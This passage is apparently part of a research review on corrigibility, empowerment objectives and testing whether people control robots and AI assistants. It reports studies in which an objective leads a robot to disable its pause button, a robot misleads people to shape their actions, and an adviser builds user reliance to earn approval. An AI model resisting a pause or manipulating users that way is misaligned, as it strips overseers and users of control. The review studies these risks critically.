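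Carey and Everitt also propose a direct method, in which the robot does its task as well as it can while meeting the three conditions. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on the person's true values, and that a designer who knew those would hardly need the person's instructions. Designers would so have to approximate the conditions, for instance by training the robot to explain the consequences of its plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Other researchers hope that giving a robot the objective of preserving people's options will also make it corrigible.

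### Non-obstruction

A robot might serve someone well only because its goals happen to match what they want now. Carey and Everitt therefore also consider what would happen if the person changed their mind, using a property called non-obstruction that Turner proposed in 2020. A robot is non-obstructive over a set of possible changes in what the person wants, and in how they then behave, if under every one of those changes it leaves them at least as well off as shutting it down would.

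They prove that a robot is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive over every change that leaves the person vigilant. This explains why the definition of obedience is so strict: if the robot would ignore even one request that the person would never make at present, some change of mind would make that request matter. The result does not cover caution, so a non-obstructive robot can still make itself indispensable.

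The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they say fails this test, because the user would be better off without the chatbot if they came to value simply being obeyed. So when someone's wishes may change, knowing what they want does not replace following their instructions.

### Corrigible but barely controllable

Non-obstruction resembles controllability, since both depend on what would happen if the person wanted something else. But non-obstruction compares the result with what would happen if the robot were switched off, whereas controllability depends on whether the person gets what they want. Three versions of the cup-fetching arm show the difference. Suppose people always notice which cup the arm is bringing and can press the switch in time.

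| Arm | Chance that someone who wants A gets A | Chance that someone who wants B gets B | Chance that someone who wants no cup is left in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches A, but stops on request | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the joystick, but resists the switch | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Follows the joystick and stops on request | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The arm that always fetches A is the fixed robot with a stop button. It is non-obstructive as well as corrigible, because someone who wants B can press the button and get nothing, which is no worse than having no robot. A robot that switched itself off every morning would also be non-obstructive.

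The arm that resists the switch gives people much more say over which cup they get. If the right cup is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, the arm is worth 6 on average to anyone who wants a cup, which makes it better than shutdown for them. But it fails a person who wants it to stop, perhaps because their sleeve has caught in the gripper.

A measure of control can miss that failure if nobody has listed stopping as a goal. With ζ set to 2 and only the two cups counted as goals, Heitzig and Potham's individual-power score is 0 bits for the arm that always fetches cup A and 0.36 bits for the arm that resists the switch. Counting "no cup" as well raises the first score to 1 bit and leaves the second at 0.36. The ranking reverses because the first arm's reliable off switch lets the person attain "no cup", which the score treats as one more goal.

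The arm with both properties scores 1.19 bits on the longer list. Its switch also makes the joystick more useful. Stopping the arm when it goes for the wrong cup turns a loss of 10 into 0, which raises the arm's average value from 6 to 8 for people who want a cup. If they can push the joystick again after stopping the arm, their chance of getting the right cup within two attempts rises from 80% to 96%.

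## Making the person's options the robot's objective

People mostly need to stop or correct a robot when it has guessed their goal wrongly. Some researchers avoid this guess by rewarding the robot for increasing what the person can do, whatever the person wants. A robot arm built this way might slide two cups within the person's reach and let them choose.

### Clearing the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects aside and let them walk. To train a robot to do the second, Du and colleagues add a term to its reward:

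reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things that matter whatever the person's goal is, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the new term. The robot then learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Opening a door doesn't always raise the person's empowerment. In one illustration, opening one door adds nothing because it is too small for the person to use, and opening another adds nothing because it leads to the same place as a third.

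Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person was going. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

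| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal, with every space as a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

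Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so the block stayed there until time ran out. A real person would probably point at the block or complain, so the experiment may exaggerate how long such a mistake lasts. Du and colleagues note that a robot could also correct the mistake by switching to empowerment, since moving the block would give the person somewhere new to go.

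Computing empowerment takes too long for training with real people, so Du and colleagues also tried a faster substitute. The robot simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states vary. On the grid this worked in at least 99% of trials, but the person needed more steps (8.79 from the corner and 6.71 from the centre). The substitute assumes little noise. With the cups, it gives the same score to the responsive robot and to one that ignores the joystick and tosses a coin, because when the pushes are random, each cup is the result half the time with either robot.

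In a study using the substitute, people landed a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The robot overrode a command only if it rated the command well below the best action, as in the "nearest acceptable action" rule. With the added reward, the robot learned to stabilise the craft, and people's rate of successful landings rose significantly. The method did not outperform a robot that knew the landing site.

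### Learning from the actions people take

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace random actions with the ones people actually take. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the average of

Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, Aₜ is the person's action, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The sum runs over all times t, with later ones discounted by γ, so the robot has a reason to act now in ways that give the person influence later.

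Myers and colleagues estimate the mutual information with contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from states drawn at random. If knowing the person's action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence. The robot therefore needs records of what people did and what happened next, but no model of their goals. The researchers report that the method beat earlier ones on harder versions of the blocks task and worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

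They also prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward people get by their own standards. One assumption is that people's wishes are spread evenly over all possible states, and the cups example shows why this matters. Like goal revelation, effective empowerment is low for the responsive robot when most users want A, because nearly all the pushes are then to the left. For someone who always wants A, it is zero, so the robot would get no reward for keeping the joystick connected in case they changed their mind. Focusing on actual behaviour steers the robot away from options nobody uses, but it also weakens the protection for wishes people seldom have.

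### The laser beam

How far ahead the robot looks also affects which options it protects. In a simulation by Salge and Polani, a robot can shield a person from a laser beam, but it has a reason to step into the beam only when the person is close enough to walk through it.

Suppose someone in a corridor can step left, step right or stand still, and the robot looks three steps ahead. Without the beam, the person can reach seven positions. A beam two steps to the right leaves five, so blocking it adds log₂(7/5), or about 0.49 bits. A beam four steps away removes none of the seven positions, so blocking it adds nothing. If the robot looked four steps ahead, blocking that beam would add about 0.17 bits.

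This keeps the robot from rushing to remove obstacles that don't affect anyone. But a slow robot may start too late, because the reward for blocking the beam appears only once the person has nearly reached the beam. Salge and Polani consider the time horizon a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would oppose a restriction that limits people now and benefits them years later, as many environmental laws do.

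### From one person's power to a robot's choices

Heitzig and Potham extend the approach to many people and long periods. They start from individual power, the score that sums a person's chances of attaining each goal they might have. The robot combines the scores I of everyone affected into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. Someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ½ if ξ is 1, and someone with 10 bits adds almost nothing. Since a smaller sum means a higher P, the robot gains most by helping the least powerful.

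When ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, taking one person's last bit lowers P no matter how much the other gains. With three people who have 1 bit each, reducing one to 0 bits raises P if the other two each end up with more than 2. A higher ξ is needed to protect one person's last bit against gains to larger groups. At ξ = 3, for example, no gain to seven others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh its loss.

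The robot then adds up 2^(−ηP) over time, discounting later moments. This sum penalises swings in power. If η is 1 and we ignore the discount, 1 bit today and 1 bit tomorrow give a total of 1, while 0 bits today and 2 tomorrow give 1.25, which is worse. A further parameter penalises uncertainty about how things will turn out. The negative logarithm of the result is long-term power, L.

Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. Heitzig and Potham use this soft rule because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might sacrifice those aspects. However, the rule also means that the robot sometimes chooses an action that leads to less power. Suppose the cup-fetching arm must commit either to following the joystick, which scores 0.36 bits,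 or to always fetching A, which scores 0. If β is 5 and the other parameters are 1, it will choose the joystick only about 77% of the time. Raising β to 20 increases this to 99%, but also makes the robot exploit any flaw in the measure more reliably.

In the 2025 version of the work, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot with a slightly different form of this objective. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid, and every open square counted as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing which square the person wanted. The test involved only this one grid and one simulated person.

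### Confirmation, commitments and menus

Heitzig and Potham derive several other behaviours from small mathematical models. The robot will sometimes ask for confirmation, because an order may be a mistake and an irreversible action removes the chance to take it back. It will still obey eventually, because if it never carried out the person's orders, the person couldn't attain the goal at all.

In the paper's model, the person gives an order and the robot asks for confirmation a set number of times. If the person fails to confirm, they start again. With an error rate of 10% and a discount of 0.99 per step, the person's goal-attainment capability is 0.89 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks once. (The 2025 version says it would ask twice.) With the joystick's 20% error rate, two confirmations are best, raising capability from 0.79 to 0.93.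 At still higher error rates, the robot may ask less often, because people also make mistakes when they confirm.

The robot will also make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and acting on the labels, because the person in the model can plan better when they know what the robot will do. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with only a few buttons could sort the possible goals into one group per button, then make each button trigger the behaviour that best serves its group. The robot would thus become an assistant that follows instructions, although nobody gave it obedience as a goal.

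The robot would also limit the number of options, since people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. For a noisily rational person, the best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now describes the person's reliability. Someone who picks correctly between two cups 80% of the time should get three options if ζ is 2. With three, they get the one they want 67% of the time and have 0.42 bits of individual power, compared with 0.36 bits for two cups and 0.39 for four. But if nobody wants the third drink, adding it only lowers everyone's chance of getting whichever of A or B they want from 80% to 67%.

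### Disabling the pause button, and other side effects

Such a robot may refuse to let people pause it. An enabled pause button gives the person about 1 bit of power, because they can choose whether to pause the robot, but a paused robot can't help with anything else. Roughly, the robot leaves the button enabled only if the chance that the person pauses it at each step, multiplied by the bits of power its help adds, is less than 1. In a simulation where help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, the robot left the button enabled only if that chance was below about one in eleven. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would lose its help permanently.

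A more helpful robot therefore has more reason to disable its pause button. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, but it isn't evidence for this robot, which has no beliefs about which goal the person actually has. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether refusing to pause is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when that increases human power as they measure it. But people need a pause button most when that measurement is wrong, and Heitzig and Potham themselves give the possibility of error as their reason for the soft choice rule. A separate shutdown module of the kind Carey proposed would be safer than relying on this objective to keep the button working.

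The other side effects they list are conjectures without formal analysis. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, if everyone would do better by cooperating but nobody expects the others to, the robot could increase everyone's power by convincing each person that the others will. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, by making discoveries that only it can understand.

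Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what others actually do. Designers could also discourage people from depending on it by making it plan as though it might break down at any moment. Neither change guarantees that the person can pause the robot.

### When helping one person takes options from another

A robot that increases its user's options can reduce those of other people nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grids, each with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each move toward their own goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant is trained to serve only the user's interests.

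To measure the bystander's loss, Yang and colleagues estimate how much the bystander's actions affect the state three steps later and add up these estimates over an episode. They then subtract the total under the trained assistant from the total under an assistant that acts at random. A positive difference means that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. This method can detect a loss even if the bystander ends up in the same places, because the total drops when the assistant determines where the bystander goes.

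The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives produced significantly different results only for the assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant expected the bystander to move at random and could plan around them.

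The middling rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper counts any loss, however small, as disempowerment. An assistant that affected the bystander at random would therefore disempower them about half the time. The 96% rate is far above that, but the 27% and 31% rates suggest that a capable assistant that maximises the user's empowerment often leaves a bystander no worse off than a random one would.

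Individual layouts show how the losses happen. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed them because the user's goal never appeared there.

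Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but users reached significantly fewer goals. The 106 layouts came from a set of 110, a much higher rate of disempowerment than in the main experiment, so the new objective may work differently in typical layouts.

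A sum also lets a large gain for the user outweigh the bystander's loss. If the user goes from 3 bits to 6 and the bystander from 2 bits to 0, the sum rises from 5 to 6. The same change would be a loss under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1, because it leaves the bystander with no choice. Their training experiment included only one person, so it did not test whether the formula protects bystanders in practice.

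### Options or goals

The results from Du and colleagues favour inferring the person's goal when a designer can list the likely goals correctly. Goal inference succeeded as often as empowerment and took fewer steps. It also avoids spending effort on options nobody wants, like the board of useless switches. A clear path to both cups is little help to a person who can't lift a cup. They need the robot to fetch one, so it has to respond to some cue about which one they want.

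Those who prefer to protect options answer that the list is often wrong and that people's goals change. A robot that has guessed wrongly may block what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham add that observers can't reliably identify someone's goals from their behaviour. Their score gives cup B the same weight as cup A even if only 5% of people want B. With the 80% sensor, following the joystick therefore scores higher than ignoring it, whereas an arm that fetches the more probable cup after one reading would ignore the joystick.

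Heitzig and Potham's robot still needs a model of how people act and a list of possible goals. They expect to derive the list from what language models have learned about people in general, so nobody has to collect data on a particular user's wishes. But the score depends on how the list divides up goals. Suppose the list contains ten goals that cup A would satisfy, such as "something hot" and "something with caffeine", and only one that cup B would satisfy. The fixed robot then scores 3.3 bits and the responsive one 2.8, which reverses their order. Heitzig and Potham also consider counting every possible state as a goal, which avoids writing a list, but then each setting of a useless switch counts too.

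They suggest a middle course in which the robot learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. With the cups, this can serve the minority worse than ordinary goal inference does. If the probability of A is w and ζ is 2, the weighted sum is w for the fixed robot and 0.64 for the responsive one. The robot would therefore ignore the joystick once it estimated that more than 64% of people wanted A. A robot that only tries to bring the right cup as often as possible would do so only above 80%, because it has no added preference for reliability.

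They also suggest letting the robot infer and pursue its user's goal, but only through actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's long-term power. Under this rule, an arm that already follows the joystick could not switch to fetching A every time, no matter how sure it was that most people wanted A, because that would lower the user's score from 0.36 bits to 0. The rule would fail if the sensor were right less than 71% of the time, because the fixed robot would then score higher on individual power.

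## Testing whether people are in control, at launch and later

The scores behind those objectives all assume a model of the person, and if the model is wrong, a robot can score well even though real people cannot direct it. To find out whether people can direct a robot, a designer has to let them use it and see whether different wishes lead to different results. A test before launch can measure this for the people who take part. Robots also change how people behave, so a robot that passes at launch may leave its users with less control a year later.

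### A test with assigned goals

In ordinary use, most people want the usual thing, and nobody records what they wanted before the robot acted. A tester can get round both problems by giving people their goals:

1. List outcomes that users might sensibly want, including some that the robot considers unlikely and at least one that is missing from its own list. For the cup-fetching arm, these could be cup A, cup B, an unlisted cup C and no cup at all.
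2. Before each attempt, draw one outcome at random and tell the person but not the robot. Pay people more when they get it, so that they have a reason to try.
3. In some attempts, change the goal while the arm is moving. In others, tell the person at a random moment to stop the arm.
4. Have everyone also do the task by direct control and with a version of the robot that ignores its controls. Vary the order, and don't reveal that one version ignores them.
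5. Test the same people again after weeks or months of ordinary use.

| What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Attainment, separately for each goal | Whether a different wish leads to a different result |
| Corrections per attempt | How much work the result takes |
| Time from a new cue to a change of course | Whether someone can change their mind |
| Share of stops that work, and how far the arm travels first | Whether someone can prevent a bad outcome |

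The random draw makes people who have to get A and people who have to get B alike, on average, in other respects. If the two groups end up with different cups, the difference must come from how they used the controls or from chance.

Testing a version of the robot that ignores its controls shows how often people get the right outcome by luck. For example, everyone who has to get A from the fixed robot succeeds this way. Testing direct control shows what people can do without the robot's help, and can reveal that the help makes things worse, as it did for the monkey whose target moved.

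Measuring delays can reveal problems that success rates miss. Suppose the arm starts with an even prior, takes one reading a second and has already received ten readings of "left". Someone who now wants B has to push right for eleven seconds before the arm turns, even with a perfect sensor. If the table is long enough, they will still get B, so the success rate won't show the delay.

Testers should also score first attempts separately from later ones. An average over a long session would hide how badly newcomers do with the swapped joystick while they still trust its labels.

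People may try less hard for a cup they don't care about, and the tester's list may leave out things that users want. A second round can therefore let people choose for themselves, as long as they state their choice before the robot moves. People stated their choice first in most of Javdani and colleagues' trials with the fork.

### Why average success misleads

The table compares three versions of the arm. The second and third take three readings before choosing.

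| Arm | Success in ordinary use, if 95% want A | Success with A and B assigned equally often | Success for people who want B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Prior of 0.95 for A | 97% | 75% | 51% |
| Even prior | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The arm with the even prior comes last in ordinary use and first with assigned goals. The result from ordinary use predicts how many people will get the right cup, and the result with assigned goals measures how much the cup they get depends on what they do. The average over assigned goals can still hide a failure. A robot that always delivers nine of ten goals and never delivers the tenth averages 90%, so a tester should also report the lowest success rate for any single goal.

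The result of a test also depends on what counts as success. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied AI assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants wrote a letter of suspension instead of a cancellation, and 75.0% of the people who met this substitution sent the assistant's letter. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent were faithful to the instruction. The assistant that changed the letter would therefore score higher on completed tasks. For this reason, Yang uses a separate criterion, faithful enactment, which means that the completed action carries out the current instruction.

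### How many people to test

Car makers similarly have to estimate how many people could avoid harm if something went wrong, for example if the steering motor turned by itself. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, a hazard is in class C0 if people can generally control it, C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. A higher class can lead to stricter design requirements, depending also on how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises.

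The RESPONSE code of practice, which came out of European research projects on driver assistance, recommends testing twenty ordinary drivers. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance that all twenty would cope is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, and it is lower if fewer could. This is below the usual 5% limit, so if all twenty cope, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that more than 85% of drivers can.

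That claim falls short of the 90% that defines C2. If exactly 90% of drivers could cope, all the drivers in a test of twenty would still cope 12% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 90% or less takes 29 successes in a row, and ruling out 99% or less takes 299. ISO 26262 still allows twenty out of twenty as support for a C2 rating. According to its guidance, a test of the 99% level may need too many people to be feasible.

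The twenty-driver test also rejects many good systems. If 95% of drivers can cope with a system, all twenty will do so only 36% of the time. A test with thirty drivers that allows one failure would pass the same system 55% of the time, and it gives nearly the same protection against bad systems. If only 85% of drivers can cope, the system passes 4.8% of the time.

For a robot with several possible goals, each goal needs its own sample. Suppose twenty ordinary users try the fixed arm, and 95% of people want A and the rest want B. There is a 36% chance that none of the twenty wants B, and the arm then passes with a perfect score. Each sample also needs different people, because twenty attempts by one dexterous engineer mainly show what that engineer can do.

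The car industry uses "controllability" in a narrower sense, to mean whether people can avoid harm. A driver who brings a faulty car safely to a halt passes the test, even if they don't get where they wanted to go. The closest equivalent for the arm is the test of whether people can stop it.

### Whether people feel in control

Testers can measure attainment without asking anyone, but they have to ask people whether they feel in control. Three studies from 2025 used different ways of asking.

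Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a seven-jointed arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm's direction was a weighted average of the direction the person pushed and the robot's direction, which was straight towards the object. The experimenters set the weight on the robot's direction to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling people which. The joystick always determined the speed, so the arm stopped when the person let go. Afterwards, people rated their sense of agency by answering questions such as whether they felt they were causing the movement.

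As the robot's weight rose, people's sense of agency fell and the paths became shorter. Across 120 attempts, the correlation between felt agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The robot's weight affects both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people less efficient. In some attempts with a high robot weight, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

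Collier and colleagues also propose a measure that a robot could compute while it moves, the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm takes. If someone pushes right while the robot plans to go forward, blending the two equally moves the arm at 45 degrees to the push. Larger angles went with lower ratings. This fits a theory in which people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they see, and feel less agency when the two differ noticeably. But the angle measures control over movement, not outcomes, and is always zero for someone steering entirely by hand.

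Next, people could set the robot's weight themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. Their average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 attempts, close to full autonomy in 20.3%, and zero in 4.7%. In two thirds of attempts, the setting didn't change while the arm was moving. The researchers acknowledge that the starting value may have biased people towards 0.5 and that using the dial took attention, so these figures are weak evidence of how much help people wanted.

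Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one had a professional operator working it remotely, and the user worked the last one by remote control. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings of felt agency on a five-point scale. It gives these predictions for people who had not said that they trusted the third party:

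| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user works it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous, with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional operator works it remotely | 1.4 |

A third party's involvement lowered the ratings more than autonomy did. For people who trusted the operator, the predicted rating for the last robot rises to 2.6. Preferences also depended on risk. Participants liked autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, their overwhelming first choice was the robot they would operate themselves.

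Yang and colleagues conclude that letting users program a robot can preserve much of their sense of agency. However, only the description of the robot that learned from demonstrations offered to let users take over its controls if they were dissatisfied, so people may have valued that option more than teaching the robot. All the participants were aged 18 to 34, and none used any of the robots for the study.

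In McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), *Controllable Complementarity*, people used the system they rated. The researchers trained an AI partner for the cooking game Overcooked by rewarding it for different behaviours in different training rounds and showing it which rewards applied. Players could then set each of two behaviours, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes, to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". The 116 participants played with three versions of this partner. They could choose the settings in one version, see but not change them in another, and neither see nor change them in the third.

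At equal scores, people rated the partner whose settings they could choose 0.94 points more effective and 0.83 points more enjoyable, on a 21-step scale, than the one whose settings they could only see. Each extra dish delivered went with about 0.64 points of rated effectiveness, so the difference in effectiveness was equivalent to about one and a half dishes. Ratings of predictability didn't differ between the two. When people could choose a partner for a last round, they were most likely to pick the one they could adjust.

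People didn't always choose the settings that scored best. In three of the five kitchens, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. People may also not have known which settings worked best, since they had only three rounds with the adjustable partner in each kitchen before choosing.

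### When felt and actual control come apart

A person can have a lot of control over the outcome but feel that they have little. A user may have more control with a reliable operator who fetches whichever cup they ask for than with a remote they can barely work. In the household survey, the robot that participants would work themselves got the highest average ratings for agency, but some ranked it lower because they doubted they could work it well. People also kept some control over the arm when the robot's weight was 1, because they could stop it by letting go of the joystick, but the ratings hardly reflect this.

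The opposite error, feeling in control without being in control, is more dangerous because nobody complains. A user who wants A may feel fully in control of the fixed robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) showed in an experiment that people who feel they understand a robot can also be wrong about what it is trying to do.

Ten people used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other earned a reward for getting the person involved, and at the start of the task it pushed the pendulum off balance so that the person would take over. People rated their understanding of the two versions similarly, at 5.45 and 5.05 out of 7. But they agreed much less that the second robot aimed to keep the pendulum upright (3.45, compared with 5.60), although it did. Ten people are too few to show that they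 felt they understood both versions equally well, but they clearly misread the second robot despite their confidence.

Testers can measure this error with the version that ignores its controls. If people rate their control over that version at 4 out of 5, a rating of 4 for the real robot is no evidence that their input has any effect. Testers should ask for ratings before they reveal what the controls were doing. They should also ask separately about the outcome and the movement, because someone can feel in control of which cup they got but not of how the arm moved.

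### Robots that change the people they follow

The pendulum robot changed what people did by changing what they believed about it. Losey and Sadigh explain how a robot can come to do this without anyone programming it to deceive. Suppose a person and a robot are setting a table. In each of two rounds, only one of them can carry plates, and no more than two. Each gains a point for every plate on the table, but the robot loses 0.2n² points for carrying n plates, and the person loses 0.25n².

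If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates in each round. The person gets 4 points, and the robot gets 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4. If the person has to infer the robot's costs and assumes that it isn't trying to influence them, the robot does better by bringing one plate and stopping. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates themselves. The robot then gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points, and the person gets 3 − 1 = 2. If the person suspects that the robot is trying to influence them and has good reason to expect its costs to be low, they aren't fooled, so the robot goes back to carrying all four plates.

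The robot in this example follows the person's cues, but it has also learned that it can produce them. This isn't always bad for the person. In a simulation where the two pushed a table together, the misleading robot lowered the costs of both, and Losey and Sadigh think a similar method could keep rehabilitation patients from relying too much on a robot's help. In the pendulum study, though, people contributed more while the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time, so a count of keystrokes would have suggested that people's control had increased.

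The influence can build up over repeated encounters. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of a human driver. If the car always signals that it will give way, drivers learn to block it. The researchers therefore gave it an "influence" mode that rewards it for keeping the driver unsure whether it will yield. The car's penalty grows as this uncertainty, measured in bits, falls.

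Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals and met each of three versions of the car twenty times. One version was always predictable, and another was always in influence mode. The third was normally predictable but switched to influence mode when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

| Version | Median trust (out of 7) | Median comfort (out of 7) | Did drivers give way? |
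|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | Least, and less as the merges went on |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Significantly more than with the predictable version |
| Always influence | 2 | 2 | About as much as with the switching version |

Mun and colleagues present the switching version as a way to keep influence while losing less trust, and their results support this. But they measure the car's success by how little progress the human driver makes along the lane. If the driver wanted to keep going, the car succeeded by preventing that. This can be fair on a shared road, where a driver has no right to block every merge. It would be harder to defend in a robot arm that works for the person it influences.

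In simulation, drivers made as much progress around an assertive but predictable car as around the yielding one. The researchers infer that unpredictability causes people to give way. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure, which partly determined the result, and the human participants didn't encounter the assertive but predictable car.

The study also shows why one trial isn't enough. Over the twenty encounters with the predictable car, drivers gained influence as they learned to exploit it. A tester who watched only one merge would have missed this, and would also miss a change in the car's favour.

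### An adviser whose user stops checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how users of a robot that only gives advice can lose some of their control, even though they can ignore the advice and their goals stay the same. In the paper's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

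Let ε be the share of the person's decisions that follow the advice. After each round it becomes

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the latest message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If every message has an η of 0.01 and δ is also 0.01, reliance levels off at one half. If it never fades, it approaches 1.

In the numerical example, the adviser's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. If the user starts with no reliance, the message also raises ε by 0.01. Since users who defer more are assumed to approve more, this adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser discounts each round by a factor of 0.95. In a session of fifteen rounds, the discounted gains from the fourteen later rounds total 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a session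 of sixteen rounds, they total 0.102, so the adviser's best policy includes building reliance. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice in about 47% of decisions.

A check at launch can't detect a later loss of control if it only limits how far one message can change what the user does. A message can change the user's behaviour by at most ε, so if the limit is the current value of ε, every message passes however large ε has become. Oberman proves that no limit based only on the starting value of ε, and not on how long the relationship lasts, can rule out a nearly complete loss of control. Short test sessions can also mislead, because an adviser that answers honestly for fifteen rounds may have a reason to behave differently once it has a long memory.

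An externally enforced cap on ε limits how much control the user can lose. Resetting the relationship before the adviser can benefit from the user's reliance removes the adviser's reason to build that reliance. Neither safeguard restores what the user already lost by following bad advice.

No human data supports the model, and its result depends on assuming that reliance raises approval. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead, which probably makes it too pessimistic about advice. It also leaves out the skills people lose when they stop practising and changes in what they want, and these omissions make it too optimistic.

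### Evidence from real conversations

Records of chatbot use show whether anything like this happens outside a model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude for their potential to lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

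The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the assistant's words unchanged. A few who had sent such messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

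In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but it doesn't show that reliance caused the approval.

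The ratings concern the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did next. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself. Still, the cases are a problem for any test based on whether people attain their goals. If someone asks for a message and gets it, a log would record a success even if they later felt that the message wasn't theirs.

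### A check from usage logs

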